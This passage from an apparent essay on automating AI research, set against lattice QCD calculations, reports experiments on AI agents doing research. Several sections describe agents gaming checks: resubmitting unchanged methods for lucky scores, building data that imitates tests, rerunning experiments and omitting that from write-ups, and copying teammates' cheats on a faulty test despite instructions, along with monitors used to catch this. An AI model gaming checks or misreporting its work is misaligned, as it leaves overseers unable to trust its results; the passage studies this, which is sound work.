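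Agents also look for weaknesses in the checks. Chen and colleagues used one AI monitor to read each method's code before scoring it and another to compare the code with the written description. They found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the tests. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, limiting how often agents could submit work stopped them from gaming the score only when the limit was impractically low.

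Some safety researchers worry more about errors that nobody notices than about failures that everyone can see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, includes many vague tasks on which people and AI agents would miss the same mistakes. They could then be confident in a safety method that does not work.

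Lattice QCD can also produce wrong results that look sound. RBC/UKQCD's fits in 2015 looked stable, and the collaboration suspected a fault only because the phase shift disagreed with the prediction from scattering theory. Much AI research has no such prediction to check against, so a wrong number might go uncorrected.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarizes a test in which Epoch AI asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

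Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 percent. That smaller gain apparently came from existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest scores. In its notes, Fable 5 called this a way "to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly in its own, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

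Epoch AI also tested whether the agents failed only because they lacked the idea. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. In another run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original score, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

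This is one test with one target, and it may be harsh because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, while most human projects presumably produce nothing as good. A fairer comparison would give a human team the same question and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count its failures too.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about AI personas and one about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running Claude, and additional GPU credit. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

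| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They sent drafts for AI review dozens of times, and these reviews raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

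More computing would probably not have helped, because both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent. They had dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. The kaon calculation succeeded partly because physicists did change course, giving up Wilson quarks, then the effective theory, and later the single two-pion operator, each after a good deal of work.

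The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the experiment needs repeating with them.

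### Deciding what is worth trying

Lattice analysts use judgment when they choose a fit, and AI researchers use it when they choose which experiment to run next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the second kind by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, was better. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about and whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

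The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so even the best model may have been guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so skill at carrying out tasks does not seem to bring skill at judging proposals.

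People are not very good at this task either. Before the discussions, the researchers' agreement was only 53 percent, and Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent by removing the pairs that divided people most. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used very little computing and no web search. Both the people and the model might do better with more time. Even then, agreeing with experts is not the same as being right, and researchers could find out which judgments were right only by carrying out the proposals and seeing which ones succeeded.

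Accounts of who makes such decisions inside AI companies differ. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, describes agents that write code and run experiments while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both could be accurate if agents make hundreds of small choices and people make the few that determine what the project is about.

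### Training and coordination

A lattice collaboration can wait a decade for a student to become an expert, while an AI company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes, and the agents can pass on what they learn as text. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment kept a file of everything they had tried and shared their code on a common forum. Lundstrum gave a new agent the instructions and programs from an earlier calculation, and together they finished the next one in a few hours. If agents can do a job, the shortage of people trained for it largely disappears.

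Copies also make the same mistakes. If n results each have uncertainty σ and every pair of them has correlation ρ, the uncertainty of their average is

σ_average = σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With ρ = 0.5, the average of 256 agents' results has an uncertainty of 0.71σ, about the same as the average from two independent groups. Beyond a certain point, more copies of one model add little reliability, and a company gains much more by adding a model with different weaknesses.

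Agents that read each other's work can also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent did so anyway. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

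Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Vaid also planted one agent that always cheated in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

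Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning cut that number to 12 and two cut it to 2. The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were of one kind, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments, so we can't tell from these results how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

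Lattice collaborations have some protection against this kind of spread. RBC/UKQCD and MILC made their gluon fields separately, so a flaw in one group's simulation could not pass to the other's. The separation was never complete, because the groups shared methods and read each other's papers. Making separate fields also took a lot of machine time, and a company that ran several isolated teams of agents on one question would need machine time for each team's experiments too.

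An AI company could copy the useful part of this arrangement by giving the same question to teams that use different models, hiding each team's records from the others, and comparing answers only after every team has committed to one. Gao and colleagues' test suggests that using different models would help, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to fail on different lattice programs.

### What becomes scarce next

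On some tasks, agents already produce research faster than people can check it. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them, so each method came with a short paper that a person could follow.

Work could pile up in AI research for two reasons. There may be too few chips to run the experiments, in which case computing has replaced research labor as the limit, and the elasticity determines how much further extra agents can speed up progress. Or there may be enough chips but too few people who can tell which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results.

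Suppose a team has enough chips to run 200 experiments a week and ten researchers who can each spend 20 hours a week checking results. If each result takes two hours to check, the team can use only 100 results a week, and doubling its chips adds nothing. If an automatic score cuts checking to half an hour, the researchers could check 400, so the team can use all 200 results and would need more chips to get more.

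The best evidence that people are no longer the main limit comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

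The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, the kind on which agents did best in the other experiments, so the pace could double on these tasks while judgment remained scarce everywhere else.

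Outside tests fit the second explanation better. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

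For now, computing seems to limit progress first where researchers can write a reliable score, while people's judgment and checking seem to limit it first elsewhere. People can move this boundary by writing new scores, but that is itself research labor. Chen and colleagues needed several validated tests for each fault, plus one that the agents never saw. Theorists did similar work when they found the identities that Lundstrum's agents had to satisfy. However, a physicist can use an exact identity indefinitely, while a test for AI models loses its value once models have trained on its questions.
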